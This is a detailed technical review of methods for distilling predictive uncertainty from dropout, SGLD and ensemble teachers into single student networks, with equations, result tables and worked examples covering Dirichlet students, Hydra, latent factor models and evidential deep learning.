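Gal's variational interpretation of dropout rests on a result with Ghahramani. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) summarises the result as showing that dropout training approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that with a fixed dropout rate the approximate posterior doesn't narrow as data accumulate, which is a serious defect in an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

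For example, a network might have to learn one number, whose true value is 10, from noisy observations. Its output is the sum of 100 units, and dropout removes each with probability 0.5. After training, each active unit contributes about 0.2. The number of active units varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the output has a standard deviation of about 1, whether the network was trained on a hundred observations or a million. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, a proper posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 after a hundred observations and 0.001 after a million. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.1 cuts the network's standard deviation to about 0.33 without any new data.

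Deep networks are more complicated because training with dropout also penalises sensitivity to the masks, and more data may help a network find features that are less sensitive to them. But the spread need not shrink as fast as a posterior's would. Gurau and colleagues state that the variance goes to zero with infinite and sufficiently varied data, but they give no proof, and the example contradicts their claim when the dropout rate is fixed.

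Defenders reply that the dropout rate shouldn't be fixed. In the variational account it is part of the approximate distribution, so training should fit it along with the weights. Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed concrete dropout for this purpose in 2017. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) applies the method to simulated car crashes and explains that it replaces the on-or-off masks with a continuous approximation, so that gradient descent can adjust each layer's rate. An extra term in the loss favours randomness in the masks. The error that random masks add is summed over all the training examples, while the extra term stays the same, so more data should favour lower rates and a narrower spread.

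This answers the objection in principle, but not for the students described here, because their teachers used fixed dropout rates. Shen and colleagues set the rate at 0.5 for segmentation and 0.2 for depth, and Gurau and colleagues dropped 20% of units. A student that copies such a teacher also copies a spread that someone chose by hand. Learning the rate doesn't solve every problem either. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout's family of distributions as crude and adds that dropout often understates epistemic uncertainty.

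A more modest defence is that the ranking of uncertainty estimates can be useful even if their scale is arbitrary. Doubling every estimate would leave the ranking error of Shen and colleagues unchanged, and someone deciding which pixels to check by hand needs only the order. *Distilling What Matters* (2026), on language models, calls dropout uncertainty coarse and so compares only the teacher's relative level with the student's. It also turns dropout on at a rate of 0.1 in models that may not have been trained with meaningful dropout. Similarly, *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that dropout added to a trained network can compete with dropout used from the start of training, if the result is rescaled. In these uses, the spread is better understood as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to removing units from the network than as a posterior. Experiments must determine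 whether it predicts errors, and the answer can differ between tasks.

### Recent work on single-pass uncertainty

Researchers still want faster uncertainty estimates. *ELLIPSE* (2026), on robot navigation, rejects dropout and ensembles because repeated passes are too slow for real-time use. In medical imaging, *SegWithU* (2026) adds about 100,000 parameters to a segmentation network to estimate uncertainty in one pass. It took 0.23 seconds on heart scans, compared with 1.25 for Monte Carlo dropout, and 14.5 seconds on liver scans, compared with 90.4. Both methods are alternatives to dropout distillation. *EMUFormer* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of Shen and colleagues, using a teacher and student to estimate uncertainty for segmentation and depth together.

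Sampling isn't always slow, though. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses 30 passes but puts dropout just before the network's final stage. Software that stores the output of the earlier stages would have to repeat only the final one, so a student would save little time.

The most detailed recent test of dropout distillation uses tabular data. In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) started with an already trained transformer that detects outliers, such as fraudulent payments, in datasets it has never seen. They froze it and trained a small network, or head, on its internal representation of each data point. The head was trained to predict the logarithm of the standard deviation of the outlier probability over ten dropout passes. Freezing the transformer kept its outlier predictions the same.

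Training used 400,000 artificial datasets, generated as needed, which largely avoids distilling on examples the teacher has memorised. The rank correlation between the head's estimate and the dropout estimate reached almost 0.99 on new artificial data and was at least 0.90 on most of 47 real datasets. The head added less than 1% to the running time. But another head, meant to predict the detector's performance on a whole dataset, had a rank correlation of 0.95 on artificial data and about zero on real data.

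These figures show that the head copies dropout well, but not that the copied quantity is informative. An outlier probability can vary more between passes when it is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1, so the detector's ordinary output may already predict much of the ranking. Klüttermann and colleagues report no comparison with an estimate based on that output alone.

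## Students that learn the spread of the teacher's predictions

A student that learns only the average of a teacher's predictions doesn't learn how much those predictions vary. To teach students this spread, researchers have added an extra output for it, trained students to output a distribution over probability vectors, or given them a separate output layer for each network sampled from the teacher. These approaches grew out of a method that taught student classifiers only the average.

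### Sampling the teacher while the student trains

Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, sampled their teacher with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step of SGD:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{M}\sum_{i} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)\Big) + z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

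Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of training examples and $M$ the batch size. Without the noise $z_t$, this would be ordinary SGD with weight decay, and the weights would settle near a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps them moving, so over a long run they take different values roughly in proportion to the posterior probability of those values.

Training alternates between the two networks. The teacher takes one noisy step, then uses its current weights to make predictions on a newly generated batch of inputs, such as training images with a little added noise. The student takes one SGD step towards those predictions, and the teacher's next step overwrites its old weights. As with variational and dropout teachers, the student learns the average prediction over all the samples of the teacher's weights, although only one sample is in memory at a time.

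On a toy problem with 20 points in two classes, Korattikara and colleagues measured each method's divergence from a very accurate reference posterior. The divergence was 0.246 for an ordinary network, 0.007 for about 1,000 SGLD samples and 0.031 for a student the same size as the teacher. Adding a second hidden layer of ten units to the student reduced its divergence to 0.009. The average of many small networks is a more complicated function than any one of them, so a student may need to be larger than its teacher.

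Their main classification test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same architecture for teacher and student.

| MNIST | Ordinary SGD | 10,000 SGLD samples | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.0613 | 0.0419 | 0.0502 |

The student kept 86% of the improvement in error but only 57% of the improvement in negative log-likelihood, so it lost more of the gain in its probabilities than in its decisions.

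For regression, the student outputs a mean $\mu$ and a log-variance. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives the variance it learns:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(f(x \mid \theta) - \mu(x))^2\big]$$

The first term is the noise in the data, which the teacher treats as a known constant, and the second is the disagreement between sampled networks. Subtracting the constant therefore recovers the disagreement. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, the student's negative log-likelihood was 2.35, close to the teacher's 2.31 and well below an ordinary network's 2.76.

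Korattikara and colleagues gave their classifier no such output, reasoning that a softmax already captures uncertainty. But the softmax captures only the total uncertainty, because the student still learns just the average of the teacher's predictions.

### Distilling a chosen quantity

*Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera, Jalaian and Marlin, 2020) keeps the alternating loop but trains the student to predict the posterior average of any chosen function of the teacher's prediction. If the function is the prediction itself, the method is Bayesian Dark Knowledge. If it is the entropy of each sampled prediction, the student learns the expected entropy. Subtracting the expected entropy from the entropy of the average prediction gives the mutual information.

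Training on one sample at a time no longer works for the entropy, because Vadera and colleagues used absolute error as its loss. Suppose three samples have entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.3, but the number with the smallest total absolute error is the median, 0.1. The software therefore keeps a running average for each input and updates it whenever that input comes up. This requires storing an average for every training image, but not the roughly 100,000 sampled networks.

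When the student had the teacher's architecture, the results depended heavily on the dataset:

| | Teacher's negative log-likelihood | Student's | Average error in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.671 | 0.932 | 0.245 |

An entropy error of 0.245 is serious when estimating mutual information, because even samples as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a mutual information of only 0.368. The student also learns its two outputs separately, so their difference can be negative.

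In tests on digits partly covered by a square mask, the gap between teacher and student was largest for medium-sized masks, where the right amount of uncertainty differs from image to image. The teacher's predictions are easy to copy with small masks, where it is nearly certain, and with very large ones, where it gives almost the same uniform prediction for every image.

Larger students closed much of this gap. With 29% of each image masked, a student of the teacher's size had a negative log-likelihood of 0.469. Vadera and colleagues then trained much larger students with a penalty that shrinks whole groups of weights to zero, and removed the units that had lost their inputs. The best student scored about 0.30, with 6.6 times the parameters and 6.4 times the computation of the original student. The sampled teacher scored 0.269 in what appears to be the same setting. A student like this saves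 no memory compared with a single network, but it is far faster than averaging thousands of samples.

### A distribution over probability vectors

Another option is to treat the teacher's sampled predictions as data and fit a distribution to them. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, and Cui, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Monte Carlo Bayesian Prediction via Approximating Predictive Uncertainty over the Simplex*, both chose the Dirichlet distribution. For each input, the student outputs one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class, and the density of a probability vector $\pi$ is

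$$p(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The mean, $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$, is the student's prediction. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the concentration, and a high value means the samples lie close together.

In the version by Malinin and colleagues, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is an ordinary logit, so the mean is the usual softmax. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change an ordinary classifier's predictions, but a Dirichlet student can use this shift to represent concentration. For example, adding 1 to every logit keeps the prediction the same but multiplies $\alpha_0$ by 2.72.

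The loss is the average of $-\ln p(\pi \mid \alpha)$ over the teacher's samples. It depends on the samples only through the average of $\ln \pi_k$ for each class, whereas ordinary distillation depends on the average of $\pi_k$. The average logarithm also reflects how much the samples disagree. If two samples both give a class a probability close to 0.5, the average logarithm is close to $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$. If they give it 0.9 and 0.1, the average logarithm is −1.204, although the average probability is still 0.5.

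An easy way to see what the student's numbers mean is to match the mean and variance of the samples. The variance of $\pi_k$ under a Dirichlet distribution is $m_k(1-m_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$. The mutual information also has a formula:

$$I = H(m) - \Big[\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \sum_k m_k\,\psi(\alpha_k+1)\Big]$$

where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$ and the bracket is the expected entropy. Here are two teachers with the same average prediction:

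| | Disagreeing teacher | Agreeing teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| Concentration $\alpha_0$ | 0.56 | 624 |
| Fitted $\alpha$ | (0.28, 0.28) | (312, 312) |
| Mutual information of the fit | 0.409 | 0.0008 |
| Mutual information of the samples | 0.368 | 0.0008 |

A student trained on average predictions would give (0.5, 0.5) for both teachers, but the Dirichlet concentrations differ by a factor of about 1,000. The fit is accurate enough for the agreeing teacher but somewhat off for the disagreeing one, because a Dirichlet distribution can't put all its probability on two separate points. The result also depends on the fitting method, and maximum likelihood, which the student's loss implements, gives $\alpha = (0.65, 0.65)$ for the disagreeing teacher and a mutual information of only 0.262.

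### What the Dirichlet students achieved

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks from different random starting points on each of three image datasets. This is an ensemble and not a sample from a posterior, though the method treats the two alike. They compared a student of the average with a Dirichlet student:

| | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Dirichlet student |
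|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: error (%) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration error (%) | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10: negative log-likelihood | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100: error (%) | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100: calibration error (%) | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100: negative log-likelihood | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet: error (%) | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
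| Tiny ImageNet: calibration error (%) | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet: negative log-likelihood | 2.15 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.83 |

On all three datasets, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the student of the average but had a worse negative log-likelihood. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's predictions do not follow a Dirichlet distribution. If so, maximum likelihood makes the student's distribution too wide in order to cover every sample, and its mean may differ from the samples' mean. The resulting softer predictions may partly explain the better calibration. Tuning a temperature for the student of the average would test this, but Malinin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

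The disagreement helped in recognising unfamiliar images. The test used CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and scene photographs as the unfamiliar one. The student of the average scored 73.8, where 50 is chance, slightly below a single network. The Dirichlet student scored 80.6 using its total entropy and 83.8 using its mutual information, compared with 88.4 for the ensemble's mutual information. Total entropy alone therefore gave about two thirds of the Dirichlet student's ten-point gain over the student of the average.

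At the start of training, a Dirichlet student's distribution peaks near equal probabilities for all classes, while the teacher's predictions on training images are nearly one-hot, so the two hardly overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of both and lowered it to 1 as training went on, which they found essential.

Cui and colleagues instead used separate networks for the mean and the concentration, and tried other losses, including the maximum mean discrepancy. This loss compares the averages of many smooth functions under the teacher's and student's distributions, and doesn't force the student to cover every sample. With a dropout teacher on MNIST, the student matched the teacher's accuracy of 97.9% under this loss but reached 96.2% with maximum likelihood. With an SGLD teacher, whose samples lay closer together, the two losses gave about the same accuracy. The students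 took 0.44 seconds to process the test set, compared with more than 200 seconds for either teacher.

They also report that their students beat Bayesian Dark Knowledge by a wide margin, but their version of it was only 92.1% accurate. Korattikara and colleagues got 98.7% on the same dataset with the same architecture, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

Vadera and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Dirichlet students in their own loop. With the largest students on a reduced CIFAR-10, directly distilling the expected entropy gave an average error of 0.146, against 0.328 for the Dirichlet student. The two methods were closer when ranking images by mutual information. The Dirichlet student agreed better with the teacher's ranking in two of the three examples they present in full, but by margins smaller than the variation between trials.

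Maximum likelihood has another problem when there are many classes. The loss contains $\ln \pi_k$, which is −0.1 for a class with a probability of 0.9 and −13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) show that the least probable classes therefore produce the largest gradients, so the student uses its capacity on classes that hardly matter. To avoid this, they calculate a single Dirichlet distribution from the teacher's samples in advance and train the student to match it. They tested the method with 1,000 image classes and a translation vocabulary of 40,000 entries.

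The calculation adds 1 to every $\alpha_k$, which keeps the target from concentrating at the corners. For the disagreeing teacher above, it gives $\alpha = (1.49, 1.49)$, a distribution that peaks at (0.5, 0.5), where neither sample lies. The mutual information drops to 0.14, less than half the true value, so training is more stable but the target understates strong disagreement.

For regression, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) replaces the Dirichlet with a Normal-Wishart distribution, which describes how the predicted means and precisions vary across the ensemble.

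### One output layer for each teacher

A Dirichlet student describes each input separately, so it can't represent how the teachers' errors are correlated across inputs. Suppose an ensemble predicts the electricity use of 1,000 households. The errors largely cancel in the total if each member is too high for some households and too low for others, but they add up if some members are too high for every household. The spread of predictions for any one household can be the same in both cases.

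*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by keeping the members' predictions separate. The student has a shared body and one output layer, or head, for each member of the ensemble. Training starts with a single head that learns the ensemble's average prediction. Once that head has converged, it is copied once per member, and each copy learns to match its own member's predictions. Without the first phase, training sometimes failed.

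On CIFAR-10, with an ensemble of 50 small ResNets, the results were:

| | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 92.3 | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Student of the average | 89.3 | 0.360 | none |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3 | 0.439 | 0.0280 |
| Hydra | 89.9 | 0.318 | 0.0074 |

Hydra made the best predictions of the three students but reproduced only 7% of the ensemble's disagreement. Tran and colleagues call its mutual information comparable to the Dirichlet student's, but the Dirichlet student's was nearly four times as high. Hydra's heads probably stay alike because they start as copies, share their features and train on images that the ensemble members mostly agree on. On MNIST, where the members hardly disagreed, Hydra came much closer to the ensemble's level of disagreement, while the Dirichlet student greatly overestimated it.

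Because of its heads, the CIFAR-10 student also had 14 times the parameters of a single network and needed almost seven times the computation. In *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Ferianc and Rodrigues later tried to do without the separate training phases, and added a term to the loss that rewards differences between the heads.

### The deep latent factor model

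Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that small networks vary less than large ones, so copying each teacher into a small student tends to lose some of the spread. They model the ensemble as samples of a random function:

$$f(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^{\top} z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_q)$$

One student network outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and the $q$ factor loadings $\Phi(x)$. Each teacher has its own vector $z$, which is shared across all inputs. The spread at an input is $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$, and the covariance between two inputs is $\Phi(x)^{\top}\Phi(x')$, so the model captures how errors at different inputs are correlated. For classification, $f$ is the vector of logits, $z$ becomes a matrix, and another learned matrix describes how the classes vary together.

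Suppose there is one factor, $z$, and the student outputs a mean of 2 and a loading of 1 for one house, and a mean of 0 and a loading of −0.5 for another. A teacher with $z = 1$ predicts 3 and −0.5, and one with $z = -1$ predicts 1 and 0.5. Teachers that predict a higher value for the first house therefore predict a lower value for the second.

Nobody observes $z$, so Park and colleagues fit the model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates each teacher's $z_i$ from its predictions $f_i$, given the current student:

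$$V = \Big(I + \frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z_i] = \frac{V\,\Phi^{\top}(f_i - \mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part of the predictions that the factors do not explain. The other step adjusts the network by gradient descent so that $\mu + \Phi z_i$ fits the teachers' predictions better, allowing for the remaining uncertainty $V$ about each $z_i$.

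For example, a teacher might predict 3.1 and −0.4 for the two houses. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, then $V = 1/6$ and the estimate of $z$ is 0.87. Choosing the $z$ that fits this teacher best would give 1.04. Hydra in effect chooses the best fit, since it learns each head's weights as fixed numbers. Park and colleagues point to statistical research in which treating random quantities as fixed biases the estimates. Their algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution, so they begin with a simpler training phase that fits the $z_i$ directly and encourages them to look like draws from a standard normal distribution.

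At prediction time, the network runs once per input. The software draws many values of $z$ and combines each with the same $\mu$ and $\Phi$, producing as many predictions as needed with almost no extra computation.

The comparison on images includes an ensemble of separate small students and four methods that use a single network: Hydra, the Dirichlet student with precomputed targets, latent batch ensembles, and flow matching. Latent batch ensembles give each member its own scaling of shared weights and then average the scalings. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into logits.

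| | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100: calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 94.2 | 0.154 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 0.717 | 1.4 |
| Small ensemble | 92.9 | 0.238 | 3.9 | 79.3 | 1.041 | 12.9 |
| Hydra | 93.2 | 0.266 | 4.2 | 77.4 | 1.291 | 12.7 |
| Latent batch ensemble | 93.3 | 0.248 | 4.1 | 79.6 | 1.011 | 13.4 |
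| Dirichlet student | 90.9 | 0.286 | 2.1 | 67.6 | 1.236 | 7.4 |
| Flow matching | 90.6 | 0.286 | 2.8 | 64.2 | 1.674 | 11.4 |
| Latent factor model | 93.4 | 0.225 | 2.8 | 79.7 | 0.897 | 9.5 |

The latent factor model had the best negative log-likelihood of any student on both datasets, and its accuracy was at least as good as the others'. The Dirichlet student was better calibrated on both datasets, so the table doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that the latent factor model consistently led in uncertainty. But the Dirichlet student was 12 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, so few people would prefer it. No student came near the teachers' calibration.

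On six small regression datasets, the latent factor model had the best negative log-likelihood among the students on four and came second on the other two. For Boston house prices, the 95% intervals contained 96.1% of the test values for the teachers, 92.4% for the latent factor model, 90.0% for Hydra and 94.1% for the ensemble of small students. That ensemble kept the most uncertainty but had 45,000 parameters, compared with fewer than 2,000 for the latent factor model.

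In a test with four fine-tuned language models as teachers, the latent factor student had a calibration error of 9.7% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 23.3% for Hydra and 17.7% for the teachers. A faithful copy of the teachers would have been as badly calibrated as they were, so some of the student's advantage must come from something other than copying, perhaps just from less confident predictions.

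These comparisons don't include a student trained on the teachers' average prediction, which Park and colleagues dismiss as a naive approach. Nor do Park and colleagues report mutual information. The scores are good evidence that the model produces a better student than Hydra, but they all concern total uncertainty, so they don't show how much of the teachers' disagreement the student learned. All the teachers were ensembles. Park and colleagues expect the method to work unchanged with samples from a posterior but leave that for later work.

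Their theory bounds the student's error on a new input by its error at the nearest distillation input plus a term that grows with the distance between the two inputs. They therefore recommend distilling on held-out data that resemble the future inputs.

### Why a network cannot learn its own ignorance from labels

Sampling a teacher takes a lot of computation, so it is tempting to leave it out and train a Dirichlet network on the labels alone. This approach is known as evidential deep learning. A typical loss is

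$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[-\ln \pi_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term rewards high probability on the recorded class, and the second pulls the output towards a flat distribution. Together they are meant to make the output concentrated where the network has seen a lot of data and flat elsewhere.

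Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several popular losses of this kind are equivalent and work out what a network learns if it minimises them perfectly. (This is a different Shen from the author of the dropout students.) For the loss above, the answer is

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

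The learned $\alpha$ depends on the Bayes class probabilities and $\lambda$, but not on the number of training examples. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The network learns $\alpha = (71, 31)$ with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\alpha = (8, 4)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$. The mutual information is about 0.005 for the smaller $\lambda$ and 0.040 for the larger, and more data would not change either value.

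Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a flat prior and sees $n$ labels for the same input, 70% of them for the first class, ends up with $\alpha = (1 + 0.7n,\ 1 + 0.3n)$. A network with $\lambda = 0.01$ is therefore as confident as someone who has seen 100 labels, however many there really were, because the experimenter set that number by choosing $\lambda$.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, but real networks behaved similarly. When Shen, Ryu and colleagues trained evidential networks on more and more data, accuracy rose while the mutual information stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data, also changed with $\lambda$.

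Evidential networks can still be good at spotting unfamiliar images. Shen, Ryu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' losses, which resemble that of an existing detection method that trains a network to give familiar inputs a high score and others a low score. Detection generally improved as they made $\lambda$ smaller, as one would expect if the concentration is such a score. Good detection therefore isn't evidence that the network's uncertainty estimates reflect how much it has learned.

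Shen, Ryu and colleagues attribute the fault to using a single set of weights, because one network trained once on labels gives no examples of the other models that the same data would allow. A sampled teacher provides those examples, so they recommend distribution distillation as the best use of a Dirichlet network, with the same likelihood loss that Malinin and colleagues used.

They also propose a new teacher, an ensemble in which each network is trained on a different random subset of the data. The mutual information of its Dirichlet student did fall as the training set grew. This student and the student of an ordinary ensemble were also better than the evidential networks at detecting unfamiliar images and their own mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100. Both methods require training many networks before distillation can begin.

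The argument assumes that the teacher's samples come to agree on familiar inputs as data accumulate, while still disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. Samples from a dropout teacher with a fixed rate may not do this, and a student that copied such a teacher perfectly would then have the same defect as an evidential network, with the dropout rate in place of $\lambda$.

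## Student calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

A student can nearly match its teacher's probabilities on ordinary test images and still be far too confident about images of another kind. Englesson and Azizpour (2019) found both in the same experiment in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*.

The teacher was an ensemble of residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. The student was a single network of the same depth, trained only on the ensemble's average prediction, without labels or a raised temperature. On CIFAR-10 test images, the student's negative log-likelihood and Brier score were about the same as the ensemble's. Both models were also tested on photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so no class is correct for these photographs, and a good model should spread its probability over many classes.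 The student's predictions had clearly lower entropy than the ensemble's. The paper presents this result only as histograms, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

On CIFAR-100, the student lagged behind the ensemble even on familiar images. (The Brier scores here are sums over the 100 classes.)

| CIFAR-100 | Error (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 20.95 | 0.743 | 0.296 |
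| Student of the same depth | 22.92 | 0.819 | 0.320 |
| Student 1.5 times as deep | 22.16 | 0.786 | 0.310 |

Both scores mix calibration with accuracy, and Englesson and Azizpour do not report calibration error. Their results show that the student kept most of the quality of the ensemble's probabilities on familiar data, but not necessarily the ensemble's calibration.

### Why the match ends with the distillation data

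The student's loss is a sum over the distillation inputs, which include no house numbers, so two students with identical outputs on those inputs have the same loss even if their predictions for a house number differ. Those predictions depend on each student's architecture, starting weights and training.

An ensemble has low confidence on unfamiliar images because its members disagree. Suppose five networks classify an image of a house number, and each gives 0.9 to a different one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and divides the rest equally. The ensemble's highest probability is then 0.19, although every member is confident. The student is a single network, and its training doesn't prevent it from being as confident on such images as any one member. Malinin and colleagues' results fit this account, since their student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was slightly worse than an ordinary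 network at recognising unfamiliar images.

The distillation images give the student few examples of such disagreement, because the members all learned the same labels for them. Dropout students have the same problem with their teachers' training images, but it is more serious here because the student has to extrapolate to a different kind of image.

### Four changes to the recipe

Englesson and Azizpour noticed that soft targets take much longer to learn than labels. They stopped training each network in the ensemble after 85 epochs, before its negative log-likelihood on held-out images got worse, but trained the student for 2,500 epochs without overfitting. They concluded that soft targets act as a strong regulariser and proposed two ways to compensate for this.

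One option is to use a larger student. On CIFAR-100, making the student 1.5 times as deep closed 44% of the gap in negative log-likelihood and 39% of the gap in error. On CIFAR-10, deeper students were also consistently better, but deeper networks in the ensemble made no significant difference to the student.

The other is to sharpen the targets by mixing in some of the label. This had no effect on a deep CIFAR-10 student, whose negative log-likelihood stayed between 0.1572 and 0.1575 as the label's share rose from 0 to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, a share of 0.1 made the score slightly worse, raising it from 0.819 to 0.826 for the shallower student.

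They also corrected the targets for images that the ensemble gets wrong. If $p_{\max}$ is the ensemble's highest probability and $p_y$ its probability for the labelled class, the label becomes the top class when its share $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{p_{\max} - p_y + 1}$$

For example, the ensemble might give an image labelled "cat" 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The limit on the label's share is then 0.23, at which fox and cat both get 0.46 and dog gets 0.08. A share just above the limit makes cat the top class and keeps most of the information about similar classes. On CIFAR-100, the correction lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.922 to 0.920. They see some promise in this, but the scores varied by 0.004 to 0.007 between runs, so the correction may have had no effect.

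Only the last change deals with unfamiliar images. The student had been training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, with the ensemble's prediction for the unaltered original as the target. Englesson and Azizpour instead used the ensemble's prediction for each altered copy. The student's entropy on images of house numbers then rose noticeably, and stronger alterations, which usually harm ordinary training, also helped. This is probably because some crops cut off part of the object, so the ensemble members disagree and the student trains on predictions that reflect their disagreement.

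The evidence for this change is weaker than the histograms suggest. The student used for comparison was trained on sharpened targets, which would lower its entropy anyway, and it isn't clear whether the improved student was also trained on them. House numbers were also the only unfamiliar images tested.

With fixed targets, the ensemble processes each training image only once, but computing new targets for every altered copy means running 15 networks on each image in each of 2,500 epochs. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the ensemble's predictions add roughly five training steps' worth of computation to each student step. Drawing one member at random for each batch would avoid most of this extra computation, and the student would still learn the ensemble's average prediction.

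### Students that fail to match their teachers

Students also differ from their teachers on familiar images. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students only on the teacher's outputs. They then measured what they call fidelity, which is how often teacher and student choose the same class and how far apart their probabilities are.

Fidelity was high in an easy case, where a small digit classifier trained on 200 images was distilled into a student with the same architecture using tens of thousands of images. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test images. Fidelity was much lower when a ResNet-56 was distilled into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Agreement on the test set stayed below 80% even when Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data, although the student could have matched the teacher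 exactly by learning the same weights.

Better matching also made this student less accurate. With few distillation images, it was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement improved. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, better agreement came with slightly higher accuracy, because the ensemble was much more accurate than the student and the student gained more by copying it. Higher agreement still did not always bring higher accuracy. In experiments with larger ensembles, the student's accuracy stopped improving after about four networks, while its agreement with the ensemble kept rising up to 12 networks.

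The agreement students do reach with their teachers overstates how much they have copied, because two accurate classifiers agree on many images just by both being right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with a student of a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the teacher's own students did.

To find the cause, they looked at the student's training images. With ordinary crops and flips, the ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on those images. Agreement fell to 95% with the synthetic images, and to only 60% for a single teacher with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. In these cases the student failed to fully match its teacher even on the images it was trained on. More training helped little. For a smaller network, a ResNet-20, agreement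 on the training images rose from 79% after 300 epochs to 83% after 5,000.

The ResNet-20 student did match its teacher when it started close enough to the teacher's final weights. Stanton and colleagues initialized the student with a mixture of random weights and those final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled in a worse solution. At 37.5%, it reached the teacher's solution, with nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights instead made no difference to the student's predictions.

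The choice of teacher affects which weights a student can start from. A dropout, variational or Laplace teacher has one central set of weights, and a student with the same architecture can start from it, as many of the dropout students did. An ensemble has no central set, so its student can't start this way. Starting from the central weights doesn't guarantee a close match, because the student has to match an average over many networks sampled from the teacher.

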